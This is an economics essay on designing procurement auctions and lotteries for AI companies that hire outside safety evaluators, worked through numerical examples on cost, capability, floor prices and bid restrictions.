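Suppose evaluators' costs range from zero to $800,000, with one evaluator in five below $400,000 and the rest above it, and costs spread evenly within each group. Virtual cost rises to $800,000 as cost approaches $400,000, then drops to $500,000 and starts rising again. It drops because the density of evaluators quadruples at that point, so a slightly higher price brings in many more of them for the same extra rent.

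Going by virtual cost alone, the buyer would prefer an evaluator with a cost of $410,000 to one with a cost of $390,000. It can't act on this preference, because the cheaper evaluator would report $410,000.

The buyer does best by treating all costs from $300,000 to $450,000 alike, which economists call ironing. This replaces the peak and the dip in virtual cost with a flat line at $600,000, the average for the types in that range. If two evaluators are both in the range, the buyer chooses one at random and pays $450,000. If one is in the range and the other is below it, the cheaper evaluator wins and receives $375,000. Against a rival in the range, an evaluator with a cost of exactly $300,000 would earn $75,000 by reporting honestly, and the same on average by claiming a slightly higher cost, which would give it an even chance of a $150,000 profit.

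Choosing at random can save money. To fill 20 identical jobs at a single price from a pool of 100 such evaluators, a funder must offer $400,000 each and spend $8 million. It could instead let each evaluator choose between a certain job at $350,000 and a one-in-three chance of a job at $450,000. The 15 cheapest evaluators take the certain job, the next 15 enter the lottery, and five of these win, for a total of $7.5 million. (This is the buyer's version of a numerical example in Bulow and Roberts.) The lottery lets the funder hire some more expensive evaluators without giving the cheapest ones a reason to pose as them.

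The choice doesn't have to be random. Bulow and Roberts note that the seller in their example could always favour the bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet and earn just as much. But a public buyer would probably find a lottery easier to defend.

### Why the cheapest evaluator may lose

The buyer may know that evaluators' costs come from different distributions. Suppose a nonprofit's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $600,000, because donations may cover some or all of its expenses. A commercial firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $600,000. The two are equally capable, and the work is worth $1 million.

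The nonprofit's virtual cost is 2c. The firm's is 2c − $200,000, because its cost can't be below $200,000, so there are fewer lower-cost types to whom the buyer must leave a rent. If the nonprofit's cost is $350,000 and the firm's is $400,000, their virtual costs are $700,000 and $600,000. The firm wins even though its cost is $50,000 higher, and the buyer pays it $450,000, the highest cost it could have reported and still won.

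The firm effectively gets a $100,000 head start. This makes it riskier for the nonprofit to overstate its cost when that cost is low, so the buyer can pay it less. The advantage to the buyer is small, with an average gain of about $572,000, compared with $556,000 in an auction that simply hires the cheaper evaluator. A buyer that is unsure of the two cost distributions, or has to justify its choice to the losing bidder, may reasonably give up the extra $16,000 and use the simpler auction.

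In *Government procurement and international trade*, McAfee and McMillan apply Myerson's theorem to public purchasing and argue that favouring domestic suppliers costs governments less than it seems to, because equal treatment is the wrong benchmark. In *Sequential Procurement Auctions*, Luton and McAfee (1986) model two auctions in a row, where a supplier can learn from the first job, and find that the buyer may do best to handicap the first winner. An AI company that bought an evaluation for every release might likewise favour challengers over its current evaluator.

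The index can also account for known differences in capability. The buyer subtracts each evaluator's virtual cost from the value of its work, v₁ or v₂, and compares the results. Suppose both costs are evenly spread between zero and $1 million, and the work is worth $1 million from the stronger evaluator and $700,000 from the weaker. If both evaluators' costs are below their reserve prices, the stronger one wins if its cost is at most $150,000 higher than the weaker one's. The buyer credits the stronger evaluator with only half of its $300,000 advantage, because full credit would let it win while reporting higher costs and earn a larger rent.

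### What the result assumes

The buyer has to know the cost distribution. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) point out in *Procurement without Priors* that buyers often lack reliable estimates when a service is new or its technology is changing fast, and both are true of AI evaluation. A wrong distribution costs whoever sets the reserve price. Myerson warns of "garbage-in, garbage-out", but shows that honesty remains each bidder's best policy even if the seller running the auction has the wrong distribution.

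A moderate error in the reserve price costs the buyer little. In the example with two evaluators and costs up to $1 million, a reserve price of $400,000 or $600,000 still gives the buyer more than $400,000 on average. But a reserve price of $250,000 is no better than having no reserve price, and it leaves the buyer without an evaluation 56% of the time. A buyer with only a rough idea of costs should therefore worry more about setting the reserve price too low than too high, especially if a missing evaluation would harm others.

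The evaluators' costs must also be independent. This is doubtful when they hire from the same small group of people, since a rise in salaries would raise every evaluator's costs. In theory, related costs help the buyer. In a reversed version of an example by Myerson, two evaluators each have a cost of either $10,000 or $100,000, and their costs match two times in three. The buyer hires the cheaper one at its reported cost, choosing at random in a tie. But any evaluator that reports $100,000 must also accept a side bet. It pays the buyer $30,000 if the other reports $10,000, and receives $15,000 if the other reports $100,000.

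An evaluator that has the high cost breaks even on the bet, while a low-cost evaluator that claims the high cost loses $15,000 on average, which cancels its gain from the higher price. The buyer therefore gets honest cost reports and pays no rent. In practice, few evaluators would agree to pay a company $30,000 for losing a contract. The scheme also works only if evaluators don't mind risk and the buyer knows exactly how their costs are related.

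Commitment is probably the hardest assumption for an AI company to meet. Bulow and Roberts assume that the seller can promise not to hold another auction if the first one fails. A company due to release a model in two weeks, which has just turned away two evaluators for asking more than $500,000, will be tempted to call one of them back with a better offer. If the evaluators expect that call, they'll wait for it, and the reserve price will no longer push their quotes down. A company that buys evaluations regularly has more reason to refuse, since giving in once would raise the quotes it gets next time.

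The derivation also assumes one winner, although some buyers want several evaluators to check the same system. Above all, it assumes that a cost report reveals nothing about capability. If cheaper evaluators tend to be worse, v changes with c, and the low bids that win a price auction may come from the evaluators the buyer should avoid.

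## When capability rises with cost: where price competition backfires

If evaluators with higher costs are better at finding flaws, a buyer who runs a price auction will hire the weakest one available. Economists call this a lemons problem.

To analyze it, we keep cost as each evaluator's only secret but let the value of its work, v(c), rise with that cost. The buyer knows how steeply value rises across the market, but it can't check any particular evaluator's capability. Evaluators with the same cost don't have to be equally good, because v(c) can stand for their average value. The buyer's average gain from hiring an evaluator with cost c is then the virtual surplus,

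g(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c).

If v(c) rises fast enough, g(c) rises with cost too, and the buyer wants the most expensive evaluator instead of the cheapest.

### Why the buyer can't simply choose the most expensive evaluator

Incentive compatibility still means that an evaluator's chance of winning cannot rise with its cost, because this result depends only on what evaluators earn and not on how good their work is.

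Suppose a company tries to hire the most expensive evaluator anyway. It announces that the highest quote up to $1 million will win and that it will pay the winner that quote. Every evaluator then quotes $1 million, whatever its cost, and the company has to pick one at random. This amounts to a fixed-price lottery with the price set at $1 million.

If g(c) rises over the whole range of costs, the company can't do better than a lottery at a price every evaluator would accept. An evaluator's chance of winning, p(c), must stay level or fall as cost rises, so it is never higher where g(c) is higher. The average of p(c)g(c) is therefore at most the average of p(c) times the average of g(c). With n similar evaluators and one job, each wins with average probability at most 1/n. So if the average of g(c) isn't negative, the company's total gain can't exceed it, and the lottery achieves exactly that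 gain. If the average is negative, the company should hire nobody.

When g(c) falls with cost, the inequality reverses. The company then wants an evaluator's chance of winning to fall as steeply as possible as its cost rises, which a price auction achieves by always choosing the cheapest evaluator.

### How fast capability has to rise

Suppose again that two evaluators have independent costs, each spread evenly between zero and $1 million. Serious flaws would cost the company $5 million on average if nobody caught them. An evaluator whose cost is c million dollars catches any given flaw with probability q = 0.1 + 0.6c, so the cheapest possible evaluator catches 10% of flaws and the most expensive 70%. The value of the work, in millions of dollars, is v = 5q = 0.5 + 3c.

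In a price auction, the winner's cost averages $333,000, so it catches 30% of flaws and its work is worth $1.5 million. The company again pays $667,000 on average, so it gains $833,000. In a lottery that pays the winner $1 million, the winner's cost averages $500,000, so it catches 40% of flaws and its work is worth $2 million. The company gains $1 million. The lottery costs the company $333,000 more than the auction, but the better test is worth $500,000 more.

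Now suppose capability rises only half as fast, with q = 0.1 + 0.3c, so that v = 0.5 + 1.5c. The more expensive evaluator still creates more surplus, since v − c = 0.5 + 0.5c rises with cost. But the lottery's extra $333,000 now buys a test worth only $250,000 more, so the company does better with the price auction.

| Buyer's average gain, in millions of dollars | v = 0.5 + 3c | v = 0.5 + 1.5c |
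|---|---|---|
| Price auction | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Fixed-price lottery at $1 million | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Full information about both evaluators | 1.83 | 0.83 |

With full information, the company would hire the more expensive evaluator in both cases and pay only its cost. Without that information, a price high enough to attract that evaluator also goes to cheaper ones. A buyer should therefore give up price competition only if capability adds value faster than virtual cost rises, not just faster than cost rises.

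When costs are evenly spread, virtual cost rises by $2 for every $1 of actual cost. An evaluator that costs $100,000 more must therefore add more than $200,000 of value to be hired, which in this example means catching at least another 4% of flaws. If it adds only $150,000, the company should still hire the cheaper evaluator, even though it knows the expensive one's extra value exceeds its extra cost.

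Which method is better also depends on the stakes. If the flaws would cost $10 million instead of $5 million, even the evaluators whose capability rises slowly have v = 1 + 3c. The lottery then gives the company $1.5 million and the price auction $1.33 million. A company could sensibly choose between the same two evaluators by price auction for a minor update and by lottery for a riskier model.

The mix of evaluators also affects how steeply v must rise with cost before the lottery beats the auction. If cheap evaluators are more common, with F(c) = √c, half of all evaluators have costs below $250,000 and virtual cost is 3c. The lottery's high price would leave rents to so many cheap evaluators that it only ties with the auction at v = 0.5 + 3c. If expensive evaluators are more common, with F(c) = c², virtual cost is only 1.5c and the two methods tie at v = 0.5 + 1.5c.

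A buyer that cares only about its average gain doesn't need to know the slope of v exactly. If v = a + bc and costs are evenly spread, the lottery beats a price auction without a reserve price by (b − 2)/6 million dollars, and the buyer can use its best estimate of b in this formula. If the estimate is close to 2, choosing the wrong method costs little.

### Auctions and take-it-or-leave-it offers

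In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) identified when each of two simple methods is best. One is the auction. In the other, the buyer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the suppliers in a set order until one accepts. If the suppliers look alike to the buyer, the order can be random, which makes the method a fixed-price lottery. In our example, any evaluator would accept $1 million, so the buyer needs to make only one offer.

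In an earlier version of the paper, Manelli and Vincent (1992) wrote more bluntly that auctions typically deliver the lowest quality when suppliers privately know how good they are, and that auctions are optimal "in only a small class of environments". That class is small relative to all the cases the mathematics allows, but real purchases may fall into it quite often. In our example, a price auction is still best when the most expensive evaluator catches four times as many flaws as the cheapest.

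Sometimes neither method is worth using. Suppose evaluators' costs are spread evenly between $200,000 and $600,000, and the value of their work rises steadily with cost, from nothing at the lowest cost to $880,000 at the highest. An offer of $600,000 would attract every evaluator, but their work is worth only $440,000 on average. If the buyer cuts the offer to $400,000, the more capable half drop out, and the work of those who remain is worth $220,000 on average. The buyer does best to hire nobody, even though 58% of evaluators would produce work worth more than it costs them. Inviting more of them to bid wouldn't help, because g(c) is negative at every cost.

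### A floor under the bids

Capability may rise quickly with cost among cheap evaluators and slowly among expensive ones. The first few hundred thousand dollars might pay for people who can run the tests properly, and the next few hundred thousand for refinements. In that case, virtual surplus rises with cost to a peak and then falls. The buyer wants less price competition among the cheapest evaluators but can still benefit from it among the rest.

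For this case, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, propose a "lowball lottery auction". The buyer announces a floor price and an optional reserve price, and accepts only bids between them. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If several evaluators bid the floor price, the buyer draws lots among them and pays the winner the floor. An evaluator whose cost is below the floor does best to bid the floor, and one whose cost is between the floor and the reserve does best to bid its cost.

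In the paper's working version, Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022) give an example with two suppliers, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v = 4c − 2c². The results below are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Average value of the work | Average payment | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price auction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Price auction with a floor of 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Fixed-price lottery at 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

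Raising the floor slightly brings a few evaluators with higher costs into the draw, where they win more often than before and cheaper ones win less often. This helps the buyer as long as the newcomers' virtual surplus is higher than the average below the floor. Virtual surplus here is 2c − 2c², and its average over all costs up to p is p − 2p²/3. The two are equal at c = p = 3/4, which is the best floor. It is above c = 1/2, where virtual surplus peaks, because evaluators a little past the peak still have a higher virtual surplus than the average of the cheaper ones.

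A price floor makes weak evaluators win less often, but it doesn't keep them out. In this model, the evaluator with the lowest possible cost always wins an ordinary auction against one rival. With the floor at $750,000, it still wins 62.5% of the time and earns more when it does. The higher payment doesn't improve its work, so the buyer gains only because better evaluators win more often. Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (2024) quotes Nicola Persico as saying that the floor "prevents these very poor bidders from getting the contracts", which is too strong for this model.

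The floor also changes what an additional bidder is worth. When all evaluators were equally capable, a third bidder was worth more to the buyer than the best reserve price. In this example, a third bidder reduces the buyer's gain in an ordinary auction from $333,000 to $300,000, and with ten bidders the gain is only $152,000, because more bidders make it more likely that a very cheap and very weak evaluator wins. With the $750,000 floor, ten bidders give the buyer about $375,000, slightly more than two bidders do. Lopomo and colleagues prove that more bidders always help a buyer that uses the best floor, and that the best floor doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

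Many companies would rather pay the winner its own quote. They can get the same result on average by setting a minimum quote, but it has to be higher than the floor. In the example, the minimum quote is $800,000 with two evaluators and about $762,000 with three, so the company would need to know how many are bidding to set it.

Public buyers already use cruder protections against low bids. Some reject any bid far below an engineer's estimate of the cost. In an average bid auction, the buyer throws out the highest and lowest bids. Lopomo and colleagues point out that suppliers can then settle on almost any price. If everyone else quotes $1 million, a supplier that quotes less is disqualified as the lowest bidder, so nobody has a reason to undercut. A published floor avoids this problem because a bid at or above the floor never loses for being too low.

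### Banning bids in the middle

Capability could also rise fastest among the most expensive evaluators. Few outside organizations had the infrastructure to repeat OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, for instance, and spending a little more on a small team may add much less capability than having that infrastructure. As cost increases, virtual surplus could then fall before rising, so the buyer would prefer both the cheapest and the most expensive evaluators to those in between.

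A floor price doesn't help here, because the buyer wants competition among the cheapest evaluators. Zhang's solution is a "bid-restricted auction", which allows bids only within certain intervals. Evaluators whose costs fall in the same gap between intervals all bid the next permitted amount above it, and the buyer draws lots if they tie for the lowest bid. The gaps cover the costs over which ironing would average virtual surplus. The lowball lottery auction is the special case with one interval of permitted bids and a gap below it.

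Zhang's main example is a machine that earns its buyer a steady income until it breaks down. More expensive machines are more reliable, so the buyer's value rises with the seller's cost c, according to v = 1/(1.33 − c). Two sellers have costs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Virtual surplus is 0.75 at a cost of 0, falls to 0.17 at a cost of about 0.62, and rises to 1.03 at a cost of 1.

The best rule bans every bid between 0.346 and 1. Sellers with costs below 0.346 compete as usual, while the others bid 1. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 in a second-price auction and 0.394 if it chooses at random. The ban helps when both sellers have costs above 0.346, because an ordinary auction would always pick the cheaper of the two and so would often pass over a very reliable machine for a mediocre one.

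This auction needs a special payment rule because an ordinary second-price auction would lead all sellers in the gap to bid in the lower interval. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.5 faces a rival that bids 1. If the seller also bids 1, it wins half the time and expects a profit of 0.25. If it bids 0.346, it wins for certain, and the second-price rule pays it the rival's bid of 1, for a profit of 0.5.

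To stop this, the buyer pays a winner from the lower interval only 0.673, halfway between the two edges of the gap, when its rival bids 1. The seller with a cost of 0.5 would now earn only 0.173 by bidding in the lower interval, so it bids 1. A seller with a cost of 0.2 still bids its cost, because that earns it 0.473, more than the 0.4 it could expect from bidding 1.

In general, let L and H be the lower and upper edges of the gap, and let k be the number of rivals bidding H. An evaluator with a cost of c in the gap expects (H − c)/(k + 1) from bidding H as well. If it jumps below the gap and receives P, it earns P − c. The jump must not pay for any cost in the gap, and the tightest case is c = L, which gives

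P = (H + kL)/(k + 1).

The buyer can't pay less than this, because evaluators with costs just below L would then prefer to bid H.

Before using such a rule to hire evaluators, a company would need good evidence of where capability rises quickly with cost and where it rises slowly, and nobody has measured this. In Zhang's example, a company that ran a second-price auction instead would lose about 8% of the possible gain. But it would not have to justify a rule that lets an evaluator with a cost of $500,000 bid $300,000 or $1 million but not $500,000.

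### What others lose when the buyer chooses on price

Buyers that count evaluators' profits as a benefit should give up price competition in more cases. In the example with v = 0.5 + 1.5c, the company prefers the price auction, but the lottery gives the company and the evaluators a larger total gain, $750,000 compared with $667,000. If the buyer again puts weight w on its own gain and 1 − w on the total, the lottery is better whenever w is below one half. For the same reason, Lopomo and colleagues find that a buyer concerned with the total normally sets a floor at least as high as one that cares only about its own gain.

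People outside the deal may have more at stake than either side. Suppose the flaws in the same example would also cost the public $5 million on average. The company gains $83,000 by choosing the price auction, but the public loses $250,000 because the evaluator hired catches 20% of flaws on average instead of 25%. A government that counted both losses would have v = 1 + 3c and would choose the lottery.

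A public funder may still be unable to afford the lottery. Zhang gives an example in which random choice creates the most total surplus but would lose the buyer $87,500 on average, with costs again measured in millions of dollars. If the buyer has to break even on average, the best rule allows ordinary bids between $287,000 and about $434,000, plus a special bid of $1 million. After bidding, the buyer decides by lot whether the special bids count, and they do only about 3% of the time. This nearly shuts out the more expensive evaluators, and the buyer hires nobody about 31% of the time.

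### Evidence from Italian public works

The best evidence that price competition picks weak suppliers comes from construction. According to Lopomo and colleagues, the economist Francesco Decarolis found that Italian public works tended to have shorter delays and smaller cost overruns under average bid auctions than when the lowest bid won. Bids in the average bid auctions were so close together that the winner was nearly random, so the comparison suggests that choosing the lowest bidder made quality worse.

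Lopomo and colleagues then used Decarolis's data to estimate what the Italian government would have gained from the best floor price. The gain reaches 15% if suppliers' costs and quality are as closely linked as the model allows, and is about 2.5% if the link is half as strong. The researchers presented the exercise as an illustration of the method and varied the strength of the link instead of estimating it, so their results don't show whether the gain would be closer to 2.5% or 15%.

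A similar study of AI evaluators would be harder because a flaw that an evaluator missed may stay hidden for years, whereas everyone can see when a road is late. We also can't learn from the construction data whether expensive evaluators are better, or by how much.

A supplier can be cheaper than equally skilled rivals because it cuts corners. In a model by Lopomo and colleagues, the winning supplier chooses how much effort to make and expects a fine if the work is poor. Suppliers differ in how much they save by making less effort. Those that save the most do half the work, and their total cost, including the fine, is 25% lower than that of suppliers that save nothing, so they win a price auction. An evaluator that plans to skip the check for cheating could underbid a careful rival in the same way.

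### Drawing lots for a safety evaluator

Choosing a safety evaluator by lottery may seem absurd, and a regulator might reasonably ask why the company didn't look for the best team.

The company should look for the best team as far as it can. The lottery is only for evaluators that look alike after it has checked their records, staff and equipment. If one looks better, the company can make it the first offer. When Lopomo and colleagues made the suppliers in their numerical example slightly different from each other, the lottery disappeared. If both suppliers had low costs, one of them won for certain, because the buyer was no longer indifferent between them.

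*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studies an Italian reform that assigned municipal auditors at random instead of letting local politicians choose them. The reform led to lasting improvements in towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments. Its aim was to break the ties between mayors and auditors, so the results are evidence about independence. They don't show that a lottery finds more skilled auditors than a price auction would. But the effects were larger where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that the quality of the pool matters a great deal even when auditors are chosen by lottery.

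A high fixed price also attracts unskilled evaluators. In the example with v = 0.5 + 3c, the two evaluators' work is worth $2 million on average and the company pays $1 million. If two newcomers with no skill join the draw, the average value falls to $1 million and the company gains nothing. Each newcomer has a one-in-four chance of receiving $1 million for almost no work. Zhang's model leaves out the entry of new suppliers, so a company that uses a lottery has to find its own way to control admission.

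Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could accredit auditors and revoke their credentials, which would help keep such newcomers out. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. They suggest checking, among other things, whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose some careless work, but two weak evaluators would also agree if they both missed the same flaw.

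A lottery is the best choice only while the buyer can't check capability. In the example, evaluators that catch more flaws always have higher costs, so a perfect test of capability would also reveal cost. The company could then hire the better evaluator at cost and gain $1.83 million, instead of $1 million from the lottery. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $833,000 for such a test.

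## When cost and capability are separate secrets

Evaluators with the same cost can differ widely in capability. Suppose each evaluator privately knows both its cost c and its capability q, and the buyer can neither test capability nor enforce a promise about it.

A company might try to separate strong evaluators from weak ones by offering two contracts. An evaluator that claims to be weak is certain to get the job, at a price of $250,000. One that claims to be strong has an even chance of getting the job, at a price of $400,000. An evaluator with a cost of $200,000 expects a profit of $50,000 if it claims to be weak and $100,000 if it claims to be strong, so it claims to be strong. An evaluator with a cost of $50,000 expects $200,000 if it claims to be weak and $175,000 if it claims to be strong, so it claims to be weak. Both make these choices whatever their actual skill, so the menu sorts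 evaluators only by whether their costs are above or below $100,000.

### Why no menu can reveal capability

Any offer gives an evaluator a chance P of winning the job and an average payment T, counting zero when it loses. An evaluator with cost c expects a profit of T − cP, which doesn't depend on its capability q. We assume that an evaluator can't learn anything about its rivals from its own capability, so strong and weak evaluators expect the same P and T from the same report.

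Let Π(c) be the highest profit that an evaluator with cost c can get from any report. Strong and weak evaluators with that cost have the same options and value them equally, so Π(c) is the same for both.

The profit from one offer, plotted against cost, is a straight line with slope −P, and Π(c) is the upper edge of all these lines. Wherever this edge has a single slope, the lines for all the offers that are best at that cost share that slope, so those offers have the same P. They also have the same T, because their profits are equal. Strong and weak evaluators with that cost therefore win equally often and receive the same average payment.

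The exceptions are costs at kinks in the edge, where an evaluator is indifferent between offers with different chances of winning. The edge is convex, so it has at most countably many kinks. If costs have a continuous distribution, the probability that an evaluator's cost falls at a kink is zero.

Lopomo and colleagues prove the same result by comparing two routes from one type to another, one changing cost first and the other changing capability first. The total change in profit must be the same on both routes. Changing capability doesn't affect profit on either route, so changing cost must affect profit by the same amount for strong and weak evaluators. The revelation principle extends this result to mechanisms with extra rounds of bidding, entry fees or more elaborate menus.

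### Expected value given cost

Since P and T depend only on cost, the buyer's average gain from evaluators with a cost of c is P(c) times the average value of their work, minus T(c). The buyer can therefore do no better than replace v(q) with

v̄(c) = the average of v(q) among evaluators with a cost of c.

The virtual surplus becomes v̄(c) − c − F(c)/f(c), and the earlier results apply unchanged. If the virtual surplus falls with cost, a price auction is best. If it rises, a fixed-price lottery is best, because the buyer can't favour expensive evaluators directly. The buyer has to use this index even if it is a poor guide to capability, and it does not reflect differences in capability among evaluators with the same cost.

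The buyer must work out the value of each possible evaluator's report and then average those values, because the result can differ from the value of a report by an evaluator of average capability. Suppose a report is worth $1 million if the evaluator catches at least half of all flaws, and nothing otherwise. If half the evaluators at a given cost catch 80% of flaws and the other half catch 10%, their average capability is 45%. A report from an evaluator with that capability would be worthless to the buyer, but a report from an evaluator chosen at random from the group is worth $500,000 on average.

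The same reduction works when the sellers don't know their own quality. In an example by Zhang, a manufacturer buys a machine from one of two sellers whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among machines with the same cost, durability has infinite variance if that cost is above 0.2. The best rule still depends only on average durability at each cost, and it bans bids between 0.48 and 1.

### An example with four types

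Suppose two evaluators compete. Each has a cost of about 1 or 3 and does work worth 4 or 10, in units of $100,000. The table shows the probability of each type in two markets. Evaluators that are either cheap and weak or expensive and strong make up 80% of the first market and 90% of the second.

| Type | Cost | Value | 80% market | 90% market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and weak | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
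| Cheap and strong | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expensive and weak | 3 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expensive and strong | 3 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

In both markets, half the evaluators are cheap and half are strong. A cheap evaluator's virtual cost is 1. An expensive evaluator's virtual cost is 5, which is its actual cost of 3 plus the information rent of 2 that the buyer must pay cheap evaluators, which are equally common, if it hires expensive ones.

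| | 80% market | 90% market |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, cheap evaluators | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average value, expensive evaluators | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Virtual surplus, cheap evaluators | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Virtual surplus, expensive evaluators | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Buyer's gain from price competition | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Buyer's gain from a lottery at a price of 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Under price competition, the buyer hires a cheap evaluator three times in four, so its gain in the 80% market is 0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 3.8, or 4.1. The buyer gets this gain by paying a cheap winner 1 if the rival is also cheap and 2 if the rival is expensive. The cheap evaluator accepts 2 because it would have only an even chance of being paid 3 if it posed as expensive. In an ordinary second-price auction, the buyer would always pay a cheap evaluator 3 when the rival is expensive, and the buyer's gain would fall to 3.6.

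Price competition is better in the 80% market, and the lottery is better in the 90% market. The two methods would be equally good for the buyer if cost and skill matched in five out of six evaluators. A buyer that knew only how many evaluators were strong and how many were cheap could not choose between the two methods.

Records of past work may not show how strongly cost and quality are linked, either. In their study of Italian public works, Lopomo and colleagues show that their model reproduces the observed pattern of delays among winning suppliers however strong or weak the link is. To measure that link, a buyer needs to observe cost and quality for the same suppliers.

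Cost and capability could also be negatively linked, for instance if donors subsidise the best teams. If 80% of evaluators are either cheap and strong or expensive and weak, virtual surplus is 7.8 for cheap evaluators and 0.2 for expensive ones. Price competition then gives the buyer 5.9, compared with 4.0 from the lottery.

Even the best method wastes a lot of information. In the 80% market, cost accounts for only 36% of the variance in the value of evaluators' work. When two evaluators are equally cheap but one is strong and the other weak, the buyer has to choose at random. Half the time it gets the weak one, whose work is worth 6 less, a loss it would avoid if it could observe capability.

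The costs of 1 and 3 have to stand for narrow ranges. If every cheap evaluator's cost were exactly 1, the buyer could base the chance of the job on reported strength without giving evaluators a reason to lie. In the 80% market, it could offer cheap evaluators a 95% chance of the job at a price of about 2.05 if they report being strong, or a 50% chance at a price of 3 if they report being weak. Both offers give an expected profit of 1, so a cheap evaluator gains nothing by lying. Expensive evaluators would be offered a price of 3, with a 50% chance of the job if they report being strong and a 5% chance if they report being weak, and would make no profit either way. If evaluators answered honestly, the buyer would gain 4.72.

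This scheme fails if costs vary even slightly. An evaluator with a cost of 0.99 prefers the 95% chance, and one with a cost of 1.01 prefers the 50% chance, regardless of skill. No real buyer knows costs precisely enough to rely on such ties.

### Asking evaluators how good they are

A buyer that worries about quality might ask each evaluator for its price and the share of serious flaws it expects to catch, then hire the one that offers the most capability per dollar. If nobody can check these claims and exaggerating carries no penalty, every evaluator will claim to catch every serious flaw. The ranking then depends only on price, as in a price auction. In the 90% market, the buyer would gain at most 3.8, less than it would from a lottery.

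If some evaluators are honest, the method can be even worse than a price auction. Suppose a strong evaluator asks $200,000 and truthfully reports that it catches 80% of flaws, while a weak rival asks $240,000 and claims to catch them all. The rival wins because it appears to offer slightly more capability per dollar, although it is more expensive and less capable.

Capability per dollar would be a poor guide even if all the reports were true. Suppose catching every flaw is worth $1.5 million to the buyer, and value is proportional to the share caught. An evaluator that catches 20% of flaws for $100,000 offers more capability per dollar than one that catches 80% for $600,000. But the buyer's gain, value minus price, is $200,000 with the weaker evaluator and $600,000 with the stronger one.

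Online advertising has a similar problem, because an advertiser may know better than the platform how many people will click its ad. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, find that charging per click can lead advertisers to report honestly if they all have the same click rate. If each has its own rate, advertisers can manipulate workable per-click charges. Each evaluator likewise has its own capability, and missed flaws are much harder to count than clicks.

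Sellers' reports about their own quality become useful when the buyer has something to compare them with. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes that a buyer of data check each seller's reported quality against a noisy estimate and void the contract if the check fails. The buyer of an evaluation can't do this with only a clean report and the evaluator's claim about its own capability.

### Evaluators that care about finding flaws

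Many evaluators care about more than money. If an evaluator's staff care about finding flaws, a strong team gets more satisfaction from the job than a weak one and may accept a lower price. Suppose an evaluator with cost c and capability q values finding flaws at b × q. Its payoff from a payment t is then t − (c − bq), which depends on capability as well as cost.

The proof still works if we replace c with the net cost, k = c − bq. Strong and weak evaluators with the same net cost still rank every offer alike. For example, a weak evaluator with a cost of $150,000 and no interest in the work accepts the same offers as a strong one with a cost of $250,000 that would give up $100,000 to do it. Zik, in *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities*, proves a similar result for the sale of an asset to a single firm that knows several facts about it. Once the firm knows them all, any rule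 for when to sell can depend only on the firm's overall valuation.

But net cost can be a much better index than cost. In the 80% market, suppose strong evaluators get satisfaction worth 1 from the work and weak ones get none. Net cost is then 0 for cheap strong evaluators, 1 for cheap weak ones, 2 for expensive strong ones and 3 for expensive weak ones. The buyer's best policy is to hire a cheap strong evaluator if there is one, otherwise choose at random between the cheap weak and expensive strong types, and never hire an expensive weak one. The buyer's average gain rises from 4.1 to 5.7, partly because strong evaluators accept less money and partly because the buyer now hires them more often.

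The buyer would still prefer a strong, expensive evaluator to a weak, cheap one, but it can't favour the evaluator with the higher net cost. If the satisfaction were worth more than 2, this conflict would disappear, because every strong evaluator would accept a lower price than any weak one. The lowest bid would then come from a strong evaluator whenever one took part.

Reputation can work in the same way. If 30% of models have a serious flaw, a strong evaluator that catches 80% of flaws finds one in 24% of its jobs, and a weak one that catches 20% finds one in 6%. If a publicised discovery brings in $500,000 of future profit, the strong evaluator expects to gain $120,000 per job and the weak one $30,000. The strong evaluator can therefore cut its bid by $90,000 more than the weak one can. It loses this advantage if the contract keeps its findings secret.

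But a newcomer may benefit most from naming a famous client, whatever the results. If newcomers tend to be weaker, this prestige lowers weak evaluators' net costs the most, and a low bid becomes a worse sign of capability. Before relying on evaluators' motives, a buyer should ask whether the benefits to them depend on skill or just on being hired.

### Capability in several fields

An evaluator may be excellent at testing for cyberattacks and poor at testing for biological risks. If the company buys both tests in a single contract, the evaluator's profit depends only on its total cost, so the company has to average over every combination of skills that evaluators with that cost might have. Announcing that biology matters most doesn't help, because every bidder will then claim to be strong in biology.

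Separate contracts, each with its own quote, can show where each team's expertise lies. A team with cybersecurity staff might be able to do the cyber test for $100,000 but need $400,000 for the biology test, because it would have to hire biologists. Another team might have the reverse costs. A single quote of $500,000 for both tests would hide this difference.

The buyer now faces two hidden costs, and a single index may no longer be enough to rank evaluators. Incentive compatibility also requires that a small increase in an evaluator's cyber cost change its chance of winning the biology contract by exactly as much as the same increase in its biology cost changes its chance of winning the cyber contract.

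*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) calls this kind of problem "famously elusive" and notes that it has no general solution. It also explains that the person designing the rules may have reason to ignore some private information deliberately, because they are too unsure how it is distributed. A company buying two tests could hold a separate auction for each, but it would then ignore what an evaluator's cost for one test reveals about the other.

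### Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility results

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001), Jehiel and Moldovanu give the best-known results on private information with several dimensions. They ask whether payments can induce people to reveal what they know, so that the outcome is always efficient, meaning that it has the largest total gain for everyone involved.

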